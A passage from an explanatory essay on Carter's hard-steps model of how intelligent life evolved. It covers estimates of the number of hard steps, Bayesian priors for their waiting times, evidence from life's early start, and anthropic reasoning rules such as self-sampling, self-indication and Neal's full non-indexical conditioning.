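| Time left (billion years) | Best estimate of n | Largest n that is not surprising |
|---|---|---|
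| 0.9 | 4.9 | 16 |
| 1.1 | 4.0 | 13 |
| 1.8 | 2.4 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 3 |

In 1983, Carter originally estimated one or two hard steps, using the Sun's lifetime. The low number surprised him because the fossil record seemed to show steady progress. A new advance, such as the placenta, appeared every 100 million years or so, which suggested several tens of steps.

Carter saw two ways to explain the mismatch. Earth might become uninhabitable much sooner than the Sun's lifetime suggested, because of some unforeseen climate change. Or most of the apparent advances might have been unnecessary for civilisation, which could perhaps have arisen among egg-laying animals. He preferred the second explanation, but later climate models supported the first by lowering the estimate of the time left to about a billion years.

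In 2007 Carter therefore raised his estimate to five or six steps, with a likely range of four to eight. He added that a two-step scenario would be more plausible if Earth has 2 billion years or more left. The recent estimate of 1.8 billion years is close to that.

Others who assumed about 1 billion years left reached similar numbers. Graham and colleagues report that the Earth scientists Andrew Watson and David Waltham both got about four or five, and Watson's own best guess was four. In 1998, Hanson instead used the pattern of events in the fossil record and got seven to nine. He estimated a typical gap of 0.3 billion years, which implied that Earth had only about 0.3 billion years left. Current estimates are at least three times that. If the time left varies as in the model, with an average of 0.3 billion years, the chance of having 0.9 billion or more is about 5%.

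These estimates are less precise than they look because they come from a single arrival date. With 0.9 billion years left, five hard steps make our arrival date only 2.4 times as probable as one hard step does. With 1.8 billion years left, three steps fit best, but they make the date only 1.5 times as probable as one step does. The date is therefore consistent with either one hard step or eight.

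The estimate also depends on when the window opened. Animals could not have lived on Earth until the air held enough oxygen, which Carter took to be within about the last billion years. If the window opened only then and will close in another billion years, humans arrived about halfway through it, and the estimate falls back to one or two hard steps. Carter rejected this way of counting because life itself produced the oxygen. He considered the rise in oxygen either a hard step or a direct result of one, so he counted the wait for it as part of the window.

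We cannot infer how rare intelligence is from the number of hard steps. A single step could have an expected waiting time of a trillion years, while five steps might each have one only slightly longer than the window.

### Do the steps fall where the model puts them?

If Earth passed through several hard steps, they should be spread fairly evenly across its history, so people have looked for events that fit this pattern. Mills and colleagues compared eight published lists of candidate steps, after merging entries that described the same event in different words.

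| Candidate step | Lists that include it (out of 8) |
|---|---|
| Origin of life | 8 |
| *Homo sapiens*, or human intelligence | 8 |
| Complex cells with a nucleus (eukaryotes) | 6 |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | 5 |
| Animals with many cells | 4 |
| Lasting oxygen in the atmosphere | 2 |
| Seven others, such as the first animals with backbones | 1 each |

In 1983 Carter suggested two candidates for hard steps, the genetic code and the last advance in brain development. The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler listed ten in 1986, and added the rule that a hard step must have happened only once. Carter's 2007 list had six: life, photosynthesis by bacteria, complex cells, sexual reproduction, large animals, and civilisation.

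Watson's work started from a different kind of list. Centauri Dreams' *Life as Rarity in the Cosmos* (2008) describes the model, whose steps might include the joining of separate replicating molecules into chromosomes. Nautilus counts seven candidates in his paper. Mills and colleagues object that Watson and Hanson both drew on the "major transitions in evolution", a list that biologists made for another purpose. The list covers occasions when independent living things combined into a larger unit, as when cells formed animals. Some transitions of this kind, such as the one that produced the colonial Portuguese man o' war, have nothing to do with human origins.

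Mills and colleagues took the five most popular candidates for hard steps and dated each by the oldest evidence that nobody seriously disputes. The gaps between these dates average 0.84 billion years. For five hard steps in a window of 5.3 billion years, the model predicts an average gap of 5.3 / 6, or 0.88 billion years. Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps, but they accept that this agreement makes the model more plausible.

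The agreement is much less impressive than it looks, because any three events between the first evidence of life and the present would have given the same average gap. The four gaps always add up to that period, about 3.4 billion years, so they average 0.84 billion. The fit also doesn't single out five steps. With four candidate steps, the average gap would be 1.12 billion years against a predicted 1.06, and with six it would be 0.67 against 0.76.

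The spread of the gaps is a better test, and the model fits it poorly because the candidates are more evenly spaced than hard steps should be. The shortest gap is about 0.5 billion years and the longest is between 1.1 and 1.4 billion, whereas the model predicts averages of about 0.15 billion for the shortest and 2.2 billion for the longest. If five steps fell at random in the window, there would be about a 1.5% chance that every gap, including those before the first step and after the last, lasted at least 0.5 billion years.

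One likely reason is that people chose the candidates after seeing the dates. Regular spacing has been a criterion for hard steps since Hanson and Watson proposed it, so an event that fits the pattern is more likely to make the list. If the list must start with life and end with humans, there are 165 ways to choose the three middle steps from the eleven other candidates in the table, and some of those choices are bound to look regularly spaced.

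Carter's list of six shows how much freedom this allows. Geologists divide Earth's history into four eons, and one step per eon would give four. Two of the eons are about twice as long as the others, so Carter assigned two steps to each of the longer eons and reached six. Life also seems to have started too soon after Earth became habitable to be a hard step. To keep it on the list, he adopted Paul Davies's suggestion that life began on Mars, where conditions may have been good earlier, and reached Earth on meteorites. Without Mars, he counted five steps.

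Two hard steps fit the record about as well. If Earth has 1.8 billion years left, the model puts them on average about 2.3 billion and 0.3 billion years ago. Carter gives evidence of complex cells dating from between 2.5 and 1.8 billion years ago. The obvious second step is humans, whose arrival is within the scatter the model allows. In this case, simple life could be common, and only complex cells and intelligence would be rare.

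Hanson still thinks the spacing is evidence for the model. In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, on Overcoming Bias, he grants that each big change in Earth's history might have waited for the right conditions, as Mills and colleagues suggest. But he argues that it would then be a "remarkable coincidence" for the gaps to be about equal to each other and to the time Earth has left.

If Earth has 0.9 billion years left, the time left closely matches the average gap between hard steps. If it has 1.8 billion, the time left is about twice the average gap, so there is no coincidence for the model to explain. The model is still consistent with 1.8 billion years, since with five hard steps about 18% of successful planets would have at least as large a share of their window left.

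The origin of life is a further check, because it is on every list and its date is independent of the others. With five hard steps and 0.9 billion years left, life should have taken about 0.88 billion years to appear, which fits the secure evidence of life from 3.5 billion years ago almost exactly. If LUCA lived 4.2 billion years ago, life took at most 0.2 billion years to appear. The chance of the first hard step happening that early is about 18% in the five-step case, and about 6% with two steps and 1.8 billion years left.

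Neither figure is low enough to rule out the origin of life as a hard step. Graham and colleagues calculate that, with two hard steps, the timing of life's origin would be statistically surprising only if life had appeared within about 79 million years of Earth becoming habitable. Geologists cannot yet date either event precisely enough to tell whether it did.

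## Estimating how rare intelligence is from the dates

The dates in Earth's history give a rough count of the hard steps, but working out how rare intelligence is also requires an estimate of how hard each step is. For n steps that must happen in order, the approximation from the hard-steps model becomes

P ≈ Tⁿ / (n! × τ₁ × τ₂ × … × τₙ)

where T is the length of the habitable window, the τs are the expected waiting times, and n! (n factorial) is the number of possible orders, which is 120 for five steps.

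Suppose intelligence must evolve within a window of 5.3 billion years and requires five hard steps. If each step typically takes 50 billion years, about one planet in ten million produces observers. If each typically takes 500 billion years, about one in a trillion does. A galaxy with a billion suitable planets would have about a hundred civilisations in the first case and almost certainly none in the second. But the planets that do produce observers have the same average timeline in both cases, so our late arrival fits a galaxy with a hundred civilisations as well as one where we are alone.

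Some obstacles would make intelligence rarer without changing the dates. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) extends the model with "try-once" steps, which either succeed straight away or fail for good. If only one planet in a million gets through such a step, intelligence is a million times rarer than the formula gives, but the dates on the planets that get through stay the same.

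The same paper compares evolution with human cancer, which typically requires six or seven rare mutations and becomes more likely with age, as the formula predicts. Doctors can measure how rare cancer is because they also see people who never develop it. We can't do the same for intelligence because we have seen only one planet's full history, and intelligence had to evolve there for us to see it.

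### Estimating waiting times from the dates

Earlier work on Carter's model assumed that the steps were very slow and estimated how many there were. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead chose the steps in advance and estimated the expected waiting time for each. The steps were the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence. They left out multicellular life because it seems to have evolved more than 40 times, so it cannot be very hard.

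In most of their calculations, the window opens 4.2 billion years ago and lasts 5.2 billion years. Life appears 3.8 billion years ago, complex cells 1.8 billion, sex 1.2 billion, and intelligence now. The steps otherwise follow Carter's model, so the probability of these dates can be calculated for any set of expected waiting times.

Only planets where every step succeeded have anyone to study the dates. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues correct for this selection effect by dividing the probability by the chance that all the steps finish before the window closes. The effect is easiest to see with a single step that happened 4.2 billion years into a 5.2-billion-year window. The table gives the chance that the step falls in the 100 million years around that date.

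| Expected waiting time (billion years) | Chance on any planet | Chance on a planet where the step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0045% | 0.0045% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 1.3% |
| 50 | 0.18% | 1.9% |
| 5,000 | 0.002% | 1.9% |

Without the correction, a waiting time of 5 billion years fits the date more than 400 times as well as one of 5,000 billion. With it, the longer time fits slightly better. Times much shorter than 4.2 billion years fit badly either way. As the waiting time grows, the corrected probability levels off instead of falling to zero, whether there is one step or several. The dates can therefore show that a step was not quick, but they put no upper limit on how slow it typically is.

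### How much of the result comes from the prior

The dates set no upper limit on the waiting times, so the estimate depends on which waiting times seemed possible beforehand. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used a log-uniform prior, which gives every factor of ten the same probability. It runs from 10⁻¹⁴ billion years (about five minutes, roughly as fast as bacteria can divide) to 10¹⁰ billion years.

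The table gives the probability that a planet like Earth has more than a given chance of completing all the steps. In each cell, the first figure uses only the prior and the second also uses the dates.

| Steps in the model | Chance above 1% | Chance above 1 in 10¹² | Chance above 1 in 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (life, intelligence) | 42% → 2.6% | 66% → 25% | 94% → 68% |
| 3 (adding complex cells) | 27% → 0.2% | 51% → 6% | 84% → 30% |
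| 4 (adding sex) | 18% → 0.03% | 39% → 1.4% | 71% → 11% |

With three steps, there is a 94% probability that the chance of intelligence arising is below 1 in 10¹² and a 70% probability that it is below 1 in 10²⁴. Very roughly, a chance of 1 in 10¹² means one success among the stars of our galaxy, and 1 in 10²⁴ means one in the observable universe.

Part of this pessimism comes from the prior, which gives each step about a 65% chance of being quick enough not to be a serious obstacle. The starting figures in the first column are therefore close to 0.65², 0.65³ and 0.65⁴. Each added step makes intelligence look rarer, even without the dates.

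The rest of the result came from the dates, which ruled out quick steps. More than half of the prior for each step was on waiting times under 50 million years, which fit badly with gaps of 400 million years or more. The remaining waiting times span about eleven factors of ten, and a step is likely to finish within the window only if its waiting time is in the lowest one or two. The dates fit all the longer waiting times equally well, so their relative probabilities are the same as in the prior.

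Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that their upper limit on how long a step typically takes is arbitrary, so they calculated how low it would have to be to change the conclusion. In the three-step model, they would have to lower it to about 40 billion years, eight times Earth's window, to get even a 10% probability that a planet like Earth has a better than 10% chance of producing intelligence. Raising that probability to 50% would require a limit of about 6 billion years. They consider such limits unrealistically low.

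Even if each planet has only a small chance of producing intelligence, the galaxy can contain many civilisations. If three steps each took 40 billion years on average, the worst case under that limit, about one planet in 3,000 would succeed. A billion such planets would produce more than 300,000 civilisations. Someone who doubts that any step takes longer than a few tens of billions of years can therefore accept the dates and the model and still expect many other civilisations.

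A step might take much longer if it requires a rare combination of features. If it needs a hundred features, each with two possible forms, there are about 10³⁰ combinations, and a blind search might have to try most of them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of a protein 300 units long, which could fold into more than 10²⁸⁵ shapes. Real proteins usually fold within seconds because evolution has favoured sequences that fold easily, but no comparable selection would have helped before life began.

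This is a good reason to set the upper limit high, and also a reason to distrust such calculations. Estimating a protein's folding time by counting its possible shapes, for example, gives an answer more than 10^200 times too long.

The result also weakens if the dates are uncertain. Using only the origin of life and complex cells, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a 4% probability that a planet like Earth has a better than 1% chance of developing both. That probability rises to 16% if life could have taken between 0 and 900 million years to start, and complex cells another 0.8 to 2.8 billion years. The probability that the chance is better than one in a trillion rises from 27% to 54%.

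### Kipping's 3:2 odds

In 2020 Kipping used similar dates and the same kind of selection correction, but found odds of only 3:2 that intelligence is rare. In his model, one process starts life and a second, possible only once life exists, leads to intelligence. He treated the rates of both processes as unknown and estimated them together.

Kipping rejected the log-uniform prior because someone has to choose its limits, and his results changed noticeably when he changed them. He asked instead how often each process would succeed before the window closed if we could rerun Earth's history many times. That fraction, f, must lie between 0 and 1, so nobody has to choose limits. He gave it a standard prior for yes-or-no events, the Jeffreys prior:

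density at f ∝ 1 / √(f × (1 − f))

This prior is highest near 0 and 1, so it gives more weight to processes that almost always fail or almost always succeed, and equal weight to each of the two.

The 3:2 odds mean that very slow evolution of intelligence fits the dates about one and a half times as well as all possible rates do on average, weighted by the prior. Kipping got ratios between 1.4 and 1.6 for this comparison. The ratio stays small because the average includes very slow rates. In a simplified version with a single step, it would be only 1.6 even if humans had arrived at the last possible moment. Fast evolution alone fits the dates so badly that the odds against it are effectively infinite. The 3:2 odds do not mean that there is a 60% probability that intelligence is rare.

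### Why the two analyses differ

The two analyses are largely consistent about the dates, which fit very slow evolution well and fast evolution badly. They differ in the prior probability they assign to very slow evolution. The table applies different priors to the earlier example of a single step that happened 4.2 billion years into a 5.2-billion-year window.

| Prior | Probability that under 1% of planets complete the step, before the dates | After the dates |
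|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, up to 10¹⁰ billion years (Snyder-Beattie and colleagues) | 30% | 77% |
| Log-uniform, up to 1,000 billion years | 2% | 12% |
| Jeffreys, on the fraction that succeed (Kipping) | 6% | 9% |

Lowering the upper limit of the log-uniform prior is enough to bring its estimate close to the one from the Jeffreys prior. The remaining difference comes from the number of steps. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues model several steps that can each be very slow, so the small chances of completing them multiply, while Kipping treats everything between the first cell and humans as one process.

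Neither prior is neutral. The Jeffreys prior treats success and failure alike, but it gives only about a one in 1,600 chance that fewer than one planet in a million completes the step. That chance is too low for events as poorly understood as the origin of life or of complex cells. The log-uniform prior with an upper limit of 10¹⁰ billion years gives a one in seven chance, which seems more reasonable, but nobody has a good way to choose that limit.

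Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, call our arrival near the end of Earth's habitable window only weak evidence that intelligence evolves slowly.

### What life's early start adds

In *What can rapid terrestrial biogenesis tell us about life in the universe?*, Lineweaver and Davis agree with Carter that our existence alone reveals little. But they argue that how quickly life appeared on Earth is informative, and their analysis strongly suggested that life is common on planets like Earth.

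However, observers may arise only where life starts early. Flambaum argued in a comment on that analysis that we should also expect a quick start if there were about ten crucial steps between the first cells and humans, because those steps would leave little time for the first cells to form, however improbable that was.

Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, worked out how much the early start is worth. They compared a very high rate for the origin of life with a very low one, and found that the likelihood ratio in favour of the high rate is about

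time in which life could have started and still left time for observers / time it took on Earth

If life took at most 0.2 billion years to start, and could have started at any point in 3 billion, the ratio of the second period to the first is 15. If it took up to 0.8 billion years out of a possible 0.9 billion, the ratio is only 1.1, and the early start is almost no evidence that life starts easily.

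The choice of prior can easily outweigh a ratio of this size. For example, two people might both say they know nothing about how life starts. One considers every rate from 0 to 1,000 origins per billion years equally likely, which makes her 99.9% sure that life typically appears within a billion years. The other considers every waiting time from a million years to 1,000 billion years equally likely, which makes him 99.9% sure that it typically takes longer. When Spiegel and Turner added the evidence to priors like these, neither conclusion changed much.

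Spiegel and Turner attributed Lineweaver and Davis's optimism to the first kind of prior. Lineweaver and Davis had in effect assumed that the probability of life arising within a billion years was equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, which gives very little weight to very small probabilities.

With a log-uniform prior, the evidence shifted the estimate towards a high rate but left a 12% probability that life typically takes more than a billion years to start. That figure assumes waiting times of up to 1,000 billion years, and it rises if longer ones are possible. *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008) reaches much the same conclusion. Life could be extraordinarily rare, and we would then have to be "moderately lucky, but not obscenely so" to see such an early start.

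The 2008 paper and Kipping use different formulas for the selection effect, and Brewer and colleagues show that both are correct. The 2008 formula takes the date of our arrival as given, while Kipping treats it as part of the evidence.

### Kipping's 13:1 odds for an easy origin of life

The evidence for an easy origin of life becomes stronger if LUCA lived 4.2 billion years ago. In 2025 Kipping avoided the choice of prior by comparing only the two extremes, a very fast and a very slow origin of life. The likelihood ratio in favour of the fast one is at least

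T / (2 × t)

where T is the length of the habitable window and t is the time by which life had certainly appeared. The formula applies when t is short, as it is here. With LUCA 0.2 billion years into a window of 5.3 billion, the ratio is about 13. Carbon from the 4.1-billion-year-old zircon gives about 9, and the oldest widely accepted fossils give 3 to 4. Statisticians often call a ratio above 10 strong evidence.

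The result barely depends on when Earth's window closes, since the ratio stays above 11 for any end date. If life began on Mars and then travelled to Earth, it had more time to start, and the ratio falls to between 9 and 10.5.

Kipping cautions that the estimate of LUCA's date is recent and may not hold up, which is a serious concern because so few fossils constrain it. He also cautions that even if life starts easily in conditions like those on the early Earth, such conditions may be very rare.

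Another weakness is that the formula allows for only one slow process after the origin of life. If life is one of n hard steps, the ratio is closer to T / (n × t), because the later steps also take time, so life must start early on any planet with observers. With five hard steps, the ratio falls to about 5:1. If Carter's estimate of five or six hard steps is right, life's early start is less impressive than the 13:1 odds suggest.

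A ratio of 13 also has to be multiplied by the prior odds. Someone who initially gave a fast origin of life odds of 1:1 would then give it a probability of about 93%, but someone who started at 1:1,000 would give it only about 1.3%.

Chen and Kipping (2018), in *On the Rate of Abiogenesis from a Bayesian Informatics Perspective*, simulated how much we would learn from even older traces of life, failed attempts to create life in the laboratory, and a survey of planets around other stars. Older traces can only raise the lower limit on how often life starts, and they stop adding much once they show that life began about as early as we would expect at the highest rate anyone considers possible.

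Failed laboratory experiments would lower the highest possible rate at which life originates. In the simulations, only the survey could measure the rate directly, and only if it found life on some planets but not others. For example, if 30% of 5-billion-year-old planets had life, the estimates clustered around 0.06 origins per billion years, and larger surveys gave tighter clusters.

### Easy life and rare intelligence

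Intelligence can be rare even if life starts easily, because every later step also has to happen. Suppose life typically takes 0.2 billion years to start, and two later steps each typically take 10,000 billion years. Nearly every planet that stays habitable as long as Earth would have microbes, but only about one in eight million would produce intelligence.

In 2007, Carter discussed the possibility that simple life is common but intelligence is rare, which he called "hypothesis A-minus". In "A-plus", both life and intelligence arise wherever conditions allow, and in "hypothesis B", even the simplest life is a hard step. Our late arrival is evidence against A-plus but does little to distinguish the other two. Finding simple life on many planets would favour A-minus over B.

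Kipping's two results are also compatible, since the 13:1 odds concern the rate at which life starts and the 3:2 odds concern the rate at which it becomes intelligent. The odds in favour of an easy origin of life are lowest when intelligence evolves very slowly, because observers can then exist only if life starts early. The 13:1 figure is for that case, so it already allows for intelligence being extremely rare.

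### Mistakes to look for

An estimate that leaves out the selection correction will seem to rule out very slow steps. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that without it, their method makes it almost certain that every step would happen within 100 billion years on any planet like Earth. An analysis that seems to exclude waiting times of trillions of years from Earth's history alone has probably left out the correction.

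Some people deliberately leave out part of the correction. Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, argues that the existence of life on Earth should count as evidence that life starts easily, and gets a likelihood ratio above 10. But he defines a hard origin of life as one with less than a one in ten chance, so the ratio follows from the definition once we count our existence as evidence. Whether we should count it is a separate dispute, which affects estimates of intelligence as much as estimates of life. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concede that their own conclusion would fail if we should.

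A prior that looks neutral may still favor some answers over others. One way to check is to calculate what share of planets it implies have life or intelligence before adding any evidence. Another is to change its limits and see whether the estimate changes. Kipping got clearly different answers from a log-uniform prior when he lowered its minimum rate from one event per thousand billion years to one per million billion years. An estimate that changes like this depends on the prior as much as on the dates.

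The choice to fix the number of hard steps in advance is harder to notice, because the steps often look like obvious landmarks in the history of life. In the table of results from the three models, the probability that intelligence has a better than 1% chance falls from 2.6% to 0.03% as the number of steps rises from two to four. Each added step should be both necessary for intelligence and plausibly hard, and it is uncertain whether sexual reproduction is either.

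It is safer to treat the number of hard steps as unknown. *The longevity of habitable planets and the development of intelligent life* (2016) does this, using the fact that intelligence arose once, 80% of the way through Earth's habitable window. It finds no evidence within the hard-steps model that the origin of life is slow or rare.

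## Deciding whether our own existence counts as evidence

The calculations that make intelligence look rare all include the selection correction, which removes any support a theory would get from making our existence likely. Our existence therefore doesn't favor a theory on which half of all planets produce observers over one on which one in a trillion does. Including the correction is a choice about how to reason. Fossils cannot show whether it is right, and leaving the correction out reverses the conclusion.

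### Ten civilisations or ten billion

Suppose two theories fit all the observations of astronomers and biologists equally well, but one implies that the universe contains 10 civilisations and the other implies 10 billion. People disagree about whether our existence is evidence for the second theory.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), each of us should reason as if drawn at random from all the observers who actually exist. On either theory, every observer belongs to a civilisation, so finding ourselves in one doesn't favour either theory, and the odds stay at 1:1. Carter reasoned this way in 1983, before the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the assumption.

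Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), our existence is evidence for theories on which more observers exist. The universe with 10 billion civilisations offers a billion times as many chances for us to exist, so the odds become a billion to one in its favour. People who accept SIA normally combine it with self-sampling. They first weight each theory by the number of observers it predicts. When they then learn something specific, such as when their species appeared, they reason as if they had been picked at random from those observers.

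Self-indication is appealing if existing is like being invited to take part in an experiment. If you know that researchers invited either 10 or 1,000 people from your town, receiving an invitation is good evidence that they invited 1,000. Critics reply that the analogy fails because people who aren't invited still exist, whereas there are no unborn people who missed out on existing.

### What the dates imply under each rule

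Take a single step that happened 4.4 billion years into a window of 5.3 billion years, and compare an expected wait (τ) of 4.4 billion years with one of 440 billion. The chance that a planet completes the step before its window closes is 1 − e^(−5.3/τ), which is 70% for the shorter wait and 1.2% for the longer one. The chance per billion years that the step happens at about Earth's date is

(1/τ) × e^(−4.4/τ)

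which is 0.084 for the shorter wait and 0.00225 for the longer one. The table applies these chances to a billion planets like Earth.

| | Expected wait of 4.4 billion years | Expected wait of 440 billion years |
|---|---|---|
| Planets that ever produce observers | 700 million | 12 million |
| Planets that produce them within 50 million years of Earth's date | 8.4 million | 225,000 |
| Share of planets with observers that have a date like Earth's | 1.2% | 1.9% |

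Someone who accepts only self-sampling compares the shares in the bottom row, which favour the wait of 440 billion years by about 1.6 to 1. This is the result with the selection correction. Someone who also accepts self-indication compares the numbers of planets in the middle row, because we might have found ourselves on any of those planets. These numbers favour the wait of 4.4 billion years by about 37 to 1, which is the result without the correction.

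With self-indication, the best-fitting typical wait for a single step is exactly the time it took, about 4.4 billion years. Much faster evolution still fits badly, with a typical wait of 0.5 billion years fitting about 280 times worse. Self-indication therefore favours the case that Carter dismissed in advance as a coincidence, in which evolution typically takes about as long as a star can keep a planet habitable. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012), a paper on whether the evolution of humans shows that engineers can build intelligent machines, also suggests that self-indication might favour a typical time of several billion years.

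Self-indication also removes much of the dispute over priors. In the earlier example of a step that happened 4.2 billion years into a 5.2-billion-year window, the log-uniform prior with a limit of 10¹⁰ billion years gave a 77% probability that fewer than 1% of planets complete the step. With self-indication, that probability falls to 0.8%. Raising the limit further makes almost no difference, because very long waits now get almost no weight.

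Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found the same when they applied self-indication to their own model. It ruled out extremely slow rates and gave a high probability to rates at which intelligence reliably evolves, so their conclusion that intelligence is extremely rare no longer held.

### The presumptuous philosopher

The best-known objection to self-indication is that it can make people far too sure of things they have not checked. Suppose one cosmological theory predicts ten trillion intelligent species and another, equally plausible, predicts ten. A philosopher who accepts self-indication would consider the first a trillion times more likely. If an experiment then contradicted the first theory, she would conclude that the experimenters had made a mistake or committed fraud, since the chance of either is much greater than one in a trillion. Bostrom rejects self-indication because of this "presumptuous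 philosopher" problem.

Shulman and Bostrom give a more extreme case. Suppose intelligence evolves either on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and the ordinary evidence favours the second theory by a trillion trillion to one. Someone who accepts self-indication should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the second theory is false. If they gave any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers like us, they would also have to become certain of it.

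Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point to similar problems with self-indication. They argue that it would practically guarantee an enormous universe, whatever cosmologists measured, support any bizarre theory with enough observers in it, and undermine every scientific result that implies fewer observers. But they do not reject it outright, and say that its plausibility is still poorly understood. *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, by the astronomer Milan Ćirković, examines several arguments for self-indication and finds them flawed or inconclusive.

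The statistician Radford Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, thinks that these objections conflate theories that differ about the size of the universe with theories that differ about how densely observers are spread through it. He finds no clear answer for theories about size, partly because nobody has a good basis for assigning prior probabilities to different sizes. Ken Olum, a physicist who defends self-indication, suggested making a theory's prior inversely proportional to the size of the universe it predicts, which would cancel the boost that self-indication gives to theories with larger universes. Neal calls this rather contrived. But whether intelligence evolves easily is a question about density, and there he thinks self-indication is right.

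One of Neal's reasons comes from the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Researchers put a woman to sleep and toss a coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice, erasing her memory of the first time. When she wakes, how likely is it that the coin landed heads? Over 1,000 repetitions, she would wake about 500 times after heads and 1,000 times after tails, which suggests the answer is a third. Self-indication gives this answer, while self-sampling alone, as usually applied, gives a half. Neal finds the arguments for a third conclusive, though Bostrom and the philosopher David Lewis have defended a half.

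Neal concedes that his position can produce uncomfortable results. For example, if you recalculated the number of Earth-like planets in the galaxy with a better theory of gravity and got a billion instead of a thousand, self-indication would make you almost certain of the new figure before you had checked your arithmetic.

He replies that contact between civilisations limits how common they can be. If other species were common enough, one of them would probably have colonised Earth or made itself known, and nobody with our memories would exist. The probability that someone like us exists is then

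p × e^(−f × p × V)

Here p measures how readily planets produce people like us, V is the size of the region of space and time from which another species could have interfered with us, and f measures how likely such a species is to do so. The probability is highest when f × p × V, the expected number of species that interfere, is 1. Our lack of visitors therefore limits how far self-indication favours common civilisations, and the odds of 37 to 1 would shrink if civilisations usually spread.

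### The Doomsday argument and the reference class

Self-sampling also has strange consequences, such as the Doomsday argument, which the philosopher John Leslie developed and attributed to Carter. About 60 billion humans have been born so far. Suppose that humanity will number either 200 billion people in total, because it dies out fairly soon, or 200 trillion, because it spreads through the galaxy. If you are a random human, you are a thousand times more likely to be roughly the 60-billionth if humanity dies out early. Someone who gave early extinction a 10% probability would have to raise it to about 99%. Self-indication cancels this shift, because it favors the longer future by the same factor of a thousand for containing a thousand times as many people.

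Leslie and Carter accept the Doomsday argument. Neal calls it absurd, mainly because its conclusion depends on the reference class, the group you imagine yourself drawn from. The conclusion changes if that group includes earlier human species or intelligent aliens. Bostrom compares choosing a reference class to choosing a prior. Neal replies that a choice of reference class, unlike a prior, doesn't express a belief about the world, so it shouldn't affect what we believe about the facts.

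The reference class might also consist of civilisations or individual people. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) describes self-sampling as a random draw of civilisations. Drawing people instead gives more weight to crowded planets, and *Copernican Reasoning About Intelligent Extraterrestrials* discusses the odd result that Earth probably has a larger population than most inhabited planets. This choice makes little difference to Carter's argument. If every civilisation kept a constant population until its planet's window closed, drawing people would raise the odds in favour of the 440-billion-year wait only from 1.6 to 1.9.

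Leaving some kinds of observer out of the reference class can matter much more. Neal imagines a dozen beings made of plasma living in the atmosphere of every star, including the Sun, whether or not the star has planets. Once they have learnt everything we know, they ask how common civilisations on planets are. They would exist whether or not planets had civilisations, so finding one on a planet around their own star is evidence for them that civilisations are common. If we use self-sampling and count only beings who live on planets, our existence is not evidence of this for us. We and the plasma beings then reach different conclusions from the same information.

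Putting everyone in one reference class restores agreement between the two groups, but their conclusion then depends on how many plasma beings there are. Both groups have strong evidence that civilisations are common if plasma beings vastly outnumber planet-dwellers, and neither does if planet-dwellers vastly outnumber plasma beings. Neal takes this dependence as a reason to prefer self-indication, because the number of plasma beings shouldn't matter to the question.

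Combining the self-indication and self-sampling rules removes the problem of choosing a reference class. Self-indication multiplies a theory's odds by the size of the class and self-sampling divides by it, which leaves the odds multiplied by the number of observers who have exactly your evidence.

### Using everything you know

Neal's own rule, full non-indexical conditioning, needs no reference class. You condition on the fact that someone with all your memories exists, and ignore the further fact that this person is you. If each civilisation has a tiny chance ε of producing a person with exactly your memories, the probability that such a person exists is about ε times the number of civilisations, provided the universe is too small to be likely to contain two such people. The rule therefore gives 37 to 1 in the one-step example, the same result as self-indication.

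Brewer and colleagues reject Neal's rule because it lets people draw overly strong conclusions from very little evidence. They imagine Alice, who has spent her life in a jail cell and starts from a log-uniform prior for the chance that life arises on a suitable planet. Under Neal's rule, her existence alone would make her 99.9% sure that this chance is above one in a thousand, and therefore that the Milky Way contains a great many planets with life.

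Their alternative, full indexical conditioning, adds the fact that Alice is the observer selected from all those who exist. If there are M observers, the probability that one of them is Alice is ε × M, and the probability of selecting her is 1/M. M cancels, and the only thing left to learn is that somebody exists:

P = ε × (1 − (1 − θφ)^N)

where N is the number of places where life could start, θ is the chance that it starts in any one of them, and φ is the chance that it then produces observers. If there are a million such places, Alice's existence counts against values of θφ far below one in a million, but hardly discriminates between larger ones. A universe with 10 civilisations does as well as one with 10 billion.

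This limits how rare intelligence can plausibly be. The correction by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues has no such limit, and their three-step model gave a 70% probability that the chance of intelligence arising on a planet like Earth is below 1 in 10²⁴. Suppose the universe contains only the 10²⁴ or so stars we can observe, each with one planet like Earth. If the chance per planet were 1 in 10³⁰, the chance that any observers existed would be only one in a million, so Alice's existence would be strong evidence against a chance that low. If the universe is much larger than the part we can see, much smaller chances remain plausible.

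The dates carry the same weight as they do under self-sampling. In the one-step example, the rule favours the 440-billion-year wait by 1.6 to 1, which fits Brewer and colleagues' conclusion that our late arrival is only weak evidence for slow evolution.

They also argue that the reference class doesn't matter as long as it is large enough. Suppose Alice was born in Wales and wants to know what share of people in the United Kingdom are Welsh. If she treats herself as a random person from the United Kingdom, her birth favours larger shares in direct proportion to their size. If she treats herself as a random person from the whole world, her birth gives the same evidence, because the Welsh share of the world is the UK's share of the world multiplied by the Welsh share of the UK. But the class must be at least as large as the group the question is about. If it contained only Alice, the rule would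 be the same as Neal's.

### Counting every animal that can feel

Self-sampling does not specify whether the class of observers should include every animal that can feel. Under self-indication or Neal's rule this makes no difference, because only beings with our evidence count in the end, and animals such as fish do not know how old the Earth is.

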